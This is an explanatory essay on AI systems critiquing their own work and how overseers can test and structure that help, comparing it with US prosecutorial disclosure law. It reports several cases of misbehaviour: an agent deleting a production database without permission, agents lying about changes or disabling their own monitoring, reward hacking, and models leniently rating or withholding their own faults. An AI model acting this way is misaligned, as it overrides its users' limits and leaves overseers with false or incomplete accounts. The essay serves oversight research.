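# When an AI system helps write the critique of itself, and how far to trust it

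## What it means for an AI system to help criticise itself

Self-critique is criticism of an AI model's output or conduct that the same model finds, drafts or improves. For example, an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, to move a program to a new server. After some hours the agent reports that it has finished, and the engineer asks it to draft a list of what it did wrong. The engineer is the overseer, the person or body that commissions the critique and bases a decision on it, in this case whether to put the program into service.

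Real agents have answered questions of this kind in opposite ways. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, causing a 30-hour outage. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, when its user asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had acted without permission and had not understood the command it ran. Six months later, OpenAI disclosed that a coding agent had falsely told its user that it had not made a change, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. The PocketOS admission is less impressive than it looks because the database was already gone when the user asked, so the agent revealed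 little that the user could not see. Live Science also cautions that a system which generates text from patterns can produce a confession without understanding what it did.

### Some technical terms

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine how likely each continuation is. Training sets these weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An agent is a language model that can use tools. It issues a command, reads the result, and issues another until it concludes that the task is done.

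A model's context is everything it can read at a given moment. It consists of turns, each labelled by writer, usually the user or the assistant, which is the model. The model has no access to other conversations unless someone copies them into its context. An overseer can therefore show a model its own work either as something it has just written or as a document of unknown origin, and the choice matters.

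Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, another model or a person. It can score only what it checks, so a model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

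Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Overseers read this chain of thought for signs of misconduct, but it is an incomplete record. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints to the answer in a question, models that used the hints acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

### Four kinds of help, three degrees of closeness

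An overseer can ask a model for help at different stages of a critique. The model can search its own work and report what looks wrong. It can draft the critique, and so also choose the order, emphasis and adjectives. It can improve a human's draft by correcting errors and adding what the human missed. Or it can check a finished report about itself and state whether the report is fair and complete. Claude has done this in reviews that Anthropic includes in its system cards, the documents in which a developer publishes its tests of a new model.

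The risks depend on the model's role. If it looks for faults, any it misses may go unnoticed. If it writes the draft, it can mention every fault and still bury the worst one in the ninth paragraph. If it edits a human's draft, the main facts are already on paper, and the main risk is what its "corrections" might soften or delete. If it checks the finished report, its approval can make a weak report seem more trustworthy than it is.

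The critic can also be more or less separate from the work. In the closest arrangement, the model criticises its work in the same conversation where it produced it. In the next, the overseer gives the same model the work in a new conversation, without the earlier history. The most distant arrangement is same-family review, in which a different model from the same developer, usually trained in similar ways, writes the criticism. Current practice mixes these arrangements. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI's Codex uses one underlying model both to write code and to review it. In Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models judged people's conversations with ChatGPT, and some of those judges were older or newer than the model under review.

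### The case for asking the model

The plainest argument for having AI systems help is the volume of work to check. Trębacz and colleagues start from the fact that AI systems write more code than people can thoroughly check. By October 2025 their AI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI, and inside the company authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Checking also often takes less work than writing, since one good counterexample is enough to reject a change that took a long search to produce. Sheahan reports a similar gain for conversations. AI judges went through millions of them, looked for signs that a user's mood had worsened, and diagnosed faults that in some cases the users had apparently not noticed.

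The other argument is that the model may have information about its conduct that nobody else has. Part of that information is only the record of commands, error messages and abandoned attempts, which an overseer who keeps the logs can give to any reviewer. The rest would depend on what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of a person who knows that she is hungry without having to watch her own behaviour. The question is whether a model has anything comparable.

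*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) offers strong evidence that an AI system can help criticise itself. It tested how well various methods detect sycophancy (bending an answer to suit the user), lies and reward hacking in one model, Qwen3.6-27B. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

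| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 0.776 |
| Have a more capable outside model read the transcript | 0.828 |
| Train a separate "observer" role that shares the model's weights | 0.907 |
| Train two larger outside models on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers trained the observer on questions about the model's behaviour whose answers they could check. Outside models trained on the same questions did far worse, so the shared weights probably provide something that the data do not. The practical advantage is smaller than that gap suggests, because an outside model with no such training already reaches 0.828. Some of the test sets were also small, with 40 cases for reward hacking. For an overseer who cannot retrain the model, the relevant result is in the first row, where simply asking the model does worse than showing the transcript to a capable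 outside model.

Other findings on privileged access conflict. Models that learned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models that learned from the same behaviour. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection from later researchers, who found that models predict any similar model well, and that a model predicts itself about as well as this similarity would lead one to expect. In another test, models estimated their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that a different model did just as well when given the same prompt and text. Inside knowledge seems to help with some questions and not others, so an overseer has to establish whether it helps with the task at hand.

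### The case against

The model may have a stake in the verdict, because a harsh critique can lead its developer to retrain or withdraw it. Whether or not a model acts on that stake, training can more simply push it towards a favourable account. If graders reward work that looks finished, a smooth account of the work will tend to score better than a frank one. Developers have rarely trained models to give frank accounts, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives this as a reason why follow-up questions are unreliable. Trębacz and colleagues write that they watch for signs that their model has learned to game its own checks, but that no clean direct measurement of this exists.

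Even without such a pull, a model could be a poor critic of itself, because the gap in its knowledge that caused a fault may also hide the fault. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined failed engineering calculations that agents had tested before submitting them. In 28.5% of these cases, the program and the agent's own test shared an unvalidated assumption or error. For instance, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and wrote the misreading into both the program and the test's expected results.

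*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured how readily models accept their own errors on questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a new context and with no indication of which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general and how plausible each error was, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

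Using a different model as the reviewer only partly solves the problem of shared blind spots. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and compared what pairs of reviews found. The findings overlapped by 52% when both reviews came from separate sessions of the same model, and by 37 to 46% when they came from different models. The difference is modest, and the study was small and had a single author. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

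### Three ways a critique fails

To an overseer, a bad self-critique usually looks like a short list of small faults, whatever caused it. The model may be unable to detect a fault, may detect it but judge it too mildly, or may detect it and withhold it. Here, "detect" means that the model identifies the fault when someone presents the same material in another form, which need not imply anything about consciousness.

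AI agents often miss their own errors even when they check their work diligently. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten agents through command-line tasks, rebuilt each agent's first complete solution and ran the official test on it. The agents checked their solutions in more than 99% of cases but caught only 61% of the wrong ones. When an agent reported an error, there was one 93% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. The 52% figure would be higher on easier tasks, where fewer first attempts are wrong. Even so, the faults an AI system reports in a self-critique are probably real, while a report of no faults is weak evidence that there are none.

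A model can also recognise a fault in its own work but judge it too mildly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated this leniency by keeping the action the same and changing only where it appeared in the conversation. Models showed self-attribution bias, rating the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in an assistant turn, as their own, than when a user presented it in a new context. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context and 0 as its own act, so it could plainly see the fault. The own-error effect in *Verification Mirage* must have another cause, since the context there was new and the authorship hidden. A new conversation may therefore reduce leniency but do little to help a model find errors it misses. Song's results fit that reading, since a fresh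 session was hardly better at finding planted errors than the original one, and the difference was not significant.

Withholding is the hardest of the three to prove. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or a human monitor, while GPT-5 judged each session independently. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it and, by the paper's count, none of high severity. Golchin and Wetter attribute this to unwillingness because the models are proficient with tools. But that proficiency does not show that a model recognised its misbehaviour, so some of the silence may be blindness. Leniency also explains part of the result, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported one case that the judge rated as severe but labelled it low-severity. Clearer examples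 of withholding come from actual use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue establishes that concealment happens outside the laboratory, but it cannot give a rate because it covers only known incidents.

Blindness, leniency and withholding need different remedies. If the model cannot see a flaw, more candour will not help, and the overseer needs information from outside the model, such as independent tests, other reviewers, and seeded flaws (known faults planted in the material to count how many the critique reports). If the model is lenient, the overseer needs to arrange the review so that the model does not see the work as its own. If the model withholds flaws it has found, the overseer needs to change the consequences of admitting them and search for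 what the critique left out.

### Why the law of disclosure is a useful comparison

Courts have long had to deal with parties who hold the evidence against their own case. A prosecutor may have a witness statement in the file that helps the defendant, and the defence cannot ask for a document that it does not know exists. The law therefore imposes a disclosure duty, which requires a party to hand over information that counts against it without waiting for the other side to find it. Lawyers have had to settle what such a duty covers, who decides whether an item is important enough to disclose, and what follows when someone breaks the duty. An overseer who asks a model for the case against itself faces the same questions, although a model cannot lose a licence as a lawyer can. AI companies have much less practice with these questions. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI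 discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI published its first reports under a new disclosure framework, on six incidents with its agents, only in September 2026.

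## Test whether the model's help finds flaws that people miss

Even a willing critic is useful only if it notices flaws that human reviewers would miss. An overseer can test this by giving the same work to people who have the model's help and people who don't, then counting the flaws each group finds. OpenAI researchers ran a trial like this in 2022, and its design is still worth copying.

### The 2022 trial

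Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, studied short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid reviewers, called labelers, wrote example summaries, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The labelers then wrote criticisms of the model's summaries, and later judged whether the model's own criticisms were valid and helpful. After each round, the researchers trained one model on all of these tasks. In a typical example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the setting was actually a video game.

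For the trial, the researchers collected three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, a labeler wrote another honestly, and the same labeler wrote a third with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Six labelers who had not seen the text then looked for flaws, two per summary, one with the model's help and one without. Those with help got a list of up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could accept with a click, edit or ignore.

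Labelers with help found about 50% more flaws, and they edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they took from the model. Part of the trial tested self-critique in the strict sense, with the same model writing both the summary and the criticisms. In that part, labelers criticised 54% of the summaries without help and 78% with it.

A longer list of criticisms could simply mean that people accept whatever a model suggests. To check, the writers of the misleading summaries recorded the flaw they had planted and later looked for it in the other labelers' reviews. Assisted labelers found it 45% of the time and unassisted labelers 27%, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The writers also judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, close to the 73% for unassisted ones. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, so invalid ones must have risen from about 0.23 to 0.39. An overseer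 using this help would have had to dismiss roughly one extra invalid criticism for every two extra valid ones.

The model's criticisms helped labelers find more flaws, even though labelers rated these criticisms as substantially less helpful than human ones. A critic can help without being better than the reviewer, as long as it notices different things. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but labelers also found more major and critical ones. People wrote the misleading summaries, so the rise from 27% to 45% shows that a model can help find flaws in someone else's work. The researchers had no list of known flaws in the model's own summaries to count against.

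### Recognising a fault and putting it into words

A person can sense that a report is wrong without being able to say where. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models have the same difficulty by comparing three abilities: producing an answer, telling a good answer from a bad one, and stating what is wrong with a bad one. They measured each ability by the quality of the answer it led to, so that all three could be compared on one scale.

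The baseline was the average quality of a single answer. To measure how well the model told good answers from bad ones, the researchers had it write two answers and estimate the probability that each contained a flaw, then kept the one with the lower estimate. To measure how well it described flaws, they had it criticise both answers. A person judged whether each criticism was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer that did better on those judgments. A perfect selector would win 75% of comparisons with an answer picked at random from the same pair. Half the time the random pick is the worse answer, and half the time it is the same answer, which is a tie and counts as half a win.

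If the model's probability estimates pick better answers than its criticisms do, the model has information about the faults that its criticisms leave out. The estimates did better with the summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models. They also did better with a logic puzzle, but the criticisms did better with six-digit addition and with multiple-choice questions about a text.

Two features of the experiment suggest that the model knew of faults it did not state. Both abilities came from the same weights, so neither could draw on knowledge the other lacked. The test also favoured the criticisms, because a person checked them and the model could get credit for a lucky guess. But "knew" may be too strong. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognise the style of a labeler whose summaries are often poor, and so expect a flaw without identifying one.

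This suggests an easy addition to any self-critique. Besides asking the model to list faults, an overseer can ask how likely the work is to contain a serious one. If the model gives a high estimate but lists no faults, a person has reason to look more closely.

### CriticGPT and the price of completeness

OpenAI next applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Both models started from the same weights, so this was a close case of same-family review.

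Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and they checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier than ranking critiques of ordinary code because they knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the score when training critics with reinforcement learning. Critics trained without the inserted bugs were much worse.

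Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors writing shorter reviews, and then to their not knowing particular software libraries well enough. They also expect that some people could beat the models, so the result depends on who the human reviewers are.

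OpenAI has described one result on naturally occurring bugs in two ways. McAleese and colleagues report that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. If the second description is correct, the result doesn't show whether the model outperforms people.

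The experiments also exposed a trade-off. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to mention the real bug, and the more likely it is to include an invented one or a trivial complaint. The researchers made this balance adjustable. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

*predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised*

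where a larger λ favours longer critiques. How thorough a critique is therefore depends partly on a setting, and McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting was best. An overseer who compares two critics only on faults found will tend to choose the one that complains more.

Critiques written by a person with CriticGPT were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than people produced alone. Contract trainers received the model's critique as a draft and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mainly filtered the model's output. OpenAI reports that a second trainer preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. However, trainers sometimes failed to remove bad comments, and they made mistakes after reading about bugs that did not exist.

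CriticGPT also helped with work that had already passed review. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second reviewers checked flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference is because CriticGPT selected which answers people rechecked, but that selection is also useful.

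### Critiques of critiques

A person also has to check a long critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether the task gets easier again with each further level of critique.

They recruited 32 graduates and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, covering English, Chinese, mathematics, visual puzzles and civil service aptitude tests. Some participants answered a question directly. Others read two of those answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. Still others read two of these critiques along with the original answers, criticised the critiques and gave their own answer. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5% and then to 90.6%. On English, it rose from 49.1% to 58.1% and then to 60.9%. The researchers added another round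 for these two subjects, and accuracy reached 93.8% on mathematics and 67.2% on English.

The later rounds also contain more people's work. A critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five separate answers. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote that took the same effort. In four of the five sets, the critique of critiques beat the best such vote by one question or less. The extra round did somewhat better, leading by 2.6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.9 in English. Much of the apparent benefit of critiquing critiques therefore comes from having more reviewers.

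The experiment more relevant to overseeing AI had a model criticise its own answers. Wen and colleagues used small and large versions of the model Qwen2.5, and chose harder questions on which both versions did better than the participants. The table gives the participants' accuracy as they saw more of the model's work.

| Questions and model | No help | Model's answers | Answers and critiques | Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques |
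|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The gain does not reliably last. The final round lowered accuracy in three of the four settings, and in the fourth, accuracy fell in the round before. These changes amount to only one to five questions, if the sets again had 64. By far the largest improvement came from simply seeing the model's answers, and much of that reflects the model's greater skill at the test. The large model alone scored 65.6% on the English questions, only 1.6 points below the people who read its answers.

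In another experiment, with no human participants, extra rounds of self-critique generally helped when a weaker model judged a stronger one. When the critic was the stronger model, it did better by criticising the answers directly. An overseer with limited time should probably ask for one round of self-critique and spend the remaining time on a second reviewer.

### Critiques that need judgement

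AI models have improved greatly since these trials, which used short texts, short programs and exam questions. Many of the critiques overseers now want are harder to grade, such as those about whether a safety test measured the right thing. The 2026 evidence on this kind of judgement is mixed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for other human experts. Nearly all the other models scored within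 the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5, even though a closely related model had written the proposals.

The human figure is uncertain. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and checked which scored higher. When one other person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs.

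A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule supports this for people, who had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. More effort helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Reversing the order of a pair of proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so an overseer who asks a model to compare two items should ask in both orders.

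An overseer cannot assume that a model that does well at other tasks is also a good judge of research. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so a result below chance may be bad luck.

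A different test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), gave a much better result. Models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported what happened. The test measured how much computing a model needed to reach the same score as a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run.

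The two tests used different tasks and scoring, so their results do not contradict each other. In TasteVal the model saw the results of its choices and could adjust, while in TASTE it had to predict what experts would prefer from the text alone. This difference suggests that a model is a more useful critic when it can run a test than when it can only give an opinion. An overseer should therefore test the model on the kind of critique they need.

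### How to run the trial

The overseer starts with a sample of work whose flaws are already known. Some should be seeded flaws, and others should be real mistakes by the model under review that independent tests or later failures exposed. Seeded flaws are easy to count, but only the model's own mistakes can test whether the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake also keeps the model from noticing it. Real mistakes that human reviewers found are probably easier than average for people to find, so using them will make the model's help look less valuable. The overseer should therefore report results for seeded flaws and real mistakes separately. The sample also needs some work with no known flaws, to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms.

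Each piece of work then goes to different reviewers under different conditions, because a person's first review would influence their second. At a minimum, one person reviews it alone and another reviews it with the model's critique. A third reviewer should have a critique from a capable model by another developer. Without that comparison, the overseer learns whether AI help is useful but not whether this particular model's help is. Every reviewer should work under each condition on different items, so that a few strong reviewers do not distort the results.

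Someone who does not know which condition a review came from should mark it against the list of known faults. Reviewers should not mark their own reviews, because McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own critiques too generously. The marker must also check claims that are not on the list, because some will be real faults that nobody had noticed. The overseer should record the severity of each fault and the time each review took.

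The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to know whether its coding agent should help review its own work. It collects 60 records of completed tasks, of which 24 have one seeded flaw each, 16 have one real mistake by the agent, and 20 have no known fault. Twelve engineers each review five records under each of the three conditions, so every record gets three reviews.

| Invented results | Engineer alone | With the agent's critique | With an outside model's critique |
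|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded flaws found (of 24) | 10 | 18 | 16 |
| Agent's real mistakes found (of 16) | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| False alarms | 12 | 21 | 20 |
| Average time per record | 30 minutes | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |

Overall, the agent's critique raised the number of faults found from 18 to 26 out of 40, but review took six more hours in total and produced nine more false alarms. If each false alarm takes 20 minutes to dismiss, the company spends nine extra hours to find eight more faults. By this measure the help is worth having, because engineers working alone found 18 faults in 30 hours and would probably find only about five more in another nine hours, perhaps fewer if they had to search the same records again.

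The company should also check how easily chance could produce the result. Suppose people found 11 faults only with the agent's help and 3 only without it. If the help made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. That is encouraging, but a larger sample would be more reliable.

The separate rows change the decision because all of the improvement from the agent's critique came from seeded flaws. Engineers who used it found no more of the agent's own mistakes than engineers working alone. They found more of those mistakes with the outside model's critique, which took the same time and avoids the risk that the agent will rate its own work leniently. On these figures the company should prefer the outside model for now. The difference between 8 and 11 out of 16 could easily be due to chance, so the company should repeat the trial with more of the agent's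 real mistakes.

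## Write down what must be disclosed: the prosecutor's duty

Even if a test shows that a model can find faults that people miss, the overseer must still tell it which faults to report. An instruction such as "list any significant problems" lets the model decide what is significant. American courts have dealt with the same problem for more than sixty years in cases about what prosecutors must disclose. Evidence in a prosecutor's file that helps the defendant is like adverse information in a self-critique, because each counts against the party that holds it.

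### The cases from 1963 to 1999

Brady and a companion, Boblit, stood trial separately in Maryland for a murder during a robbery. Brady admitted taking part but said Boblit had done the killing, and his lawyer asked the jury only to spare his life. Before the trial, the lawyer had asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but held back one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after he lost his appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that a prosecutor who withholds favourable evidence after a request denies the defendant due process, or fair legal procedure, if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment. Materiality is the test of whether evidence is important enough to require disclosure. Brady got a new trial on his sentence but not on his guilt, because Maryland's highest court had found that Boblit's confession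 could not have reduced Brady's crime below first-degree murder.

The prosecutor's good or bad faith didn't matter, because the Court wanted to ensure a fair trial, not punish the prosecutor. An overseer can likewise require a fact missing from a self-critique, whether it was left out through blindness, leniency or withholding. Boblit's confession also hurt Brady in part, since it said Brady was the one who wanted to strangle the victim. A model should similarly report a fact even if it is only partly unfavourable.

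*Giglio v. United States* (1972) extended the duty to evidence about a witness's credibility, and to facts that only a colleague knows. A bank teller was the only witness linking Giglio to a forgery scheme. One government lawyer said he had promised not to prosecute the teller if he testified. A different lawyer ran the trial and told the jury there was no such promise. He said his colleague had assured him of this. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It treated the prosecutor's office as a single body and expected large offices to set up procedures to pass information to every lawyer on a case. A coding agent has the same problem when it hands parts of a task to sub-agents, which are helper agents with their own contexts, because one agent doesn't know what another did.

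The present test of materiality comes from *United States v. Bagley* (1985). Bagley's lawyer had asked the government to disclose any deals or inducements offered to witnesses. The government handed over statements in which its two main witnesses said they had received no promise of reward. But both had signed contracts under which a federal agency would pay them if it was satisfied with the outcome, though the trial prosecutor did not know this. Five of the eight justices who took part agreed that evidence is material only if there is a "reasonable probability" that disclosing it would have changed the result. That means a probability large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to apply this test.

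Justice Blackmun also reasoned that an incomplete answer implies that the missing evidence does not exist, so the defence may stop looking for it. The more specific the request, the more natural that inference becomes. An engineer who asks an agent "Did you skip any tests?" and gets a list of unrelated faults will probably conclude that it skipped none.

In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the defence in a murder case asked for any evidence that might help clear Kyles, and the prosecution said it had none. Police files held six eyewitness statements with conflicting descriptions of the gunman. They also held several inconsistent statements from an informant who had led officers to Kyles and who had himself driven the victim's car. The files also listed the cars parked at the scene that night, and Kyles's was not among them. One jury failed to agree, and a second convicted him. The Supreme Court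 ordered a new trial by five votes to four.

The majority explained that a defendant need not show that an acquittal was more likely than not. Judges must also weigh the withheld items together, so the list of cars still counted, though it was much weaker than the witness statements. A prosecutor must learn what the police know, because otherwise the police would in effect decide what a fair trial requires.

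*Strickler v. Greene* (1999) set out three elements of a violation: the evidence favoured the defendant, the state suppressed it, deliberately or not, and the defendant suffered prejudice, meaning that the evidence was material. Strickler's lawyer had made no request because the prosecutor let him read the whole file. The file lacked a detective's notes and an eyewitness's letters. The eyewitness described a terrifying incident in court, but she had first told the detective that it seemed trivial. The Court found that Strickler had shown the first two elements but not prejudice, because other evidence strongly supported the verdict and the death sentence.

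For an overseer, Strickler's case is a warning about an agent that offers "the full log", because the overseer will see only what the log contains. The three elements are more useful for judging an omission afterwards than for instructing a model beforehand, since prejudice is much easier to assess once the whole record is available.

### Correcting a false statement

A prosecutor must also correct false testimony. In *Napue v. Illinois* (1959), a witness told a murder jury that nobody had promised him anything for testifying. The prosecutor had in fact made him such a promise, but did not correct him. The U.S. Supreme Court found a violation even though the jury had heard that a public defender had offered to do what he could for the witness. The rule applies whether the prosecutor asked for the false answer or only left it uncorrected.

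The Court applied the rule again in 2025 in the case of Richard Glossip, who had spent more than 25 years on Oklahoma's death row. The key witness, Justin Sneed, testified that he had been given lithium by mistake for a cold and had never seen a psychiatrist. Prison Legal News' *SCOTUS Overturns Oklahoma Prisoner's Death Sentence After More Than 25 Years* reports that the prosecutor already knew a psychiatrist had prescribed the lithium. Oklahoma's attorney general conceded the error. SCOTUSblog's *Glossip v. Oklahoma* records that the Court ordered a new trial by five votes to three.

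The law treats a known falsehood more strictly than a failure to disclose. When the prosecutor withheld evidence, *Bagley* requires the defendant to show a reasonable probability of a different result. When the prosecutor knowingly let false testimony stand, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025) ordinarily requires the state to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the testimony did no harm. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS grants new trial due to prosecutor’s failure to correct false testimony* (2025), the state is not excused because the defence could have spotted the falsehood.

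These points apply well to AI agents because an agent usually summarizes its work before anyone asks for a critique. If the summary contains a false sentence, a critique that lists new faults but leaves that sentence uncorrected is still misleading. The agent should correct the sentence even if the engineer could have found the truth in the logs.

### Predicting the result before the trial

A prosecutor has to apply the *Bagley* test before the trial, without the trial record that an appeal judge can use to decide whether a missing item would have mattered. Justice Marshall, who dissented in *Bagley*, considered this the test's main defect. The prosecutor knows little about the defence's strategy and so cannot tell what the defence could do with an item. A prosecutor who is sure of the defendant's guilt will tend to find contrary evidence unpersuasive. The test also encourages prosecutors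 to gamble on withholding evidence, because even if it is later discovered, the defendant must prove that it mattered.

Marshall repeated a story about a 1967 conference at which a federal prosecutor named Newman described a bank robbery to a room of state prosecutors. Several witnesses had identified the suspect, but one customer had said he was the wrong man. Newman asked who would give the defence that customer's name, and two people raised their hands. The story illustrates how unimportant an inconvenient witness can look to someone who expects to win. It is poor evidence of how often prosecutors withhold evidence, because it was an informal show of hands only four years after *Brady*, and Marshall accepted that prosecutors had since become more familiar with the rule.

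The test also has arguments in its favour. Blackmun thought that a duty to disclose every favourable item, however insignificant, would place an impossible burden on prosecutors and make convictions too easy to overturn. The majority in *Kyles* added that any rule would leave prosecutors some judgement, because they must still decide whether an item is favourable. The majority expected a careful prosecutor to disclose anything doubtful.

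Marshall proposed separating the two decisions instead. Prosecutors would disclose everything that might reasonably be considered favourable, and judges would decide afterwards whether a failure to do so had been harmless. Even if only important omissions led to new trials, Marshall expected prosecutors to behave differently when told to hand over all the favourable evidence instead of some of it.

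His argument is even stronger for self-critique because of self-attribution bias. A model that rates its own actions too leniently could, if told to report only important faults, leave out the worst one without intending to conceal it. A model also has little information about how the overseer will use its work. It may rate a wrong date format as trivial because it has not been told that auditors will read the file the next day.

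### Two rules that avoid the prediction

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, publishes model rules of professional conduct that states can adopt. Rule 3.8(d) requires a prosecutor to disclose in good time all known evidence or information that tends to negate guilt or makes the offense less serious. The ABA's *Prosecutor's Duty to Disclose Evidence and Information Favorable to the Defense* (Formal Opinion 09-454, 2009) explains that this duty applies whether or not the disclosure would affect the outcome of the case.

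The ABA's example is a street robbery. The victim and a bystander identify the defendant in a line-up, two other witnesses do not, and an informant names someone else. The prosecutor interviews the two witnesses and the informant, and decides that the witnesses did not see the robber well and that the informant is lying. The prosecutor must still disclose what all three said. The duty has no exception for weak or unreliable information, because the defence must be able to decide for itself what it can use.

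The prosecutor must also disclose enough detail for the defence to investigate, so if someone else came under suspicion, the prosecutor must say who. The disclosure must come early enough to affect decisions such as whether to plead guilty. The defendant cannot waive the duty, since it also protects the public's interest in reliable verdicts.

Not every state reads its version of the rule this way. The Tennessee Supreme Court decided that the ethical duty goes no further than *Brady* and the cases after it. The New York City Bar Association's *Prosecutors’ Ethical Obligations* (2016) supports the ABA's reading. TDCAA (2016) describes a Texas disciplinary ruling that also supports it, which held that prosecutors may not withhold favourable items because they personally consider them immaterial.

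Rule 3.8(d) also has a gap, because it covers only what the prosecutor actually knows. Prosecutors may not ignore the obvious, but the rule does not require them to search. *Kyles* requires a wide search but lets the prosecutor withhold what seems unimportant. An overseer should combine the wide search from *Kyles* with the low threshold for disclosure in Rule 3.8(d).

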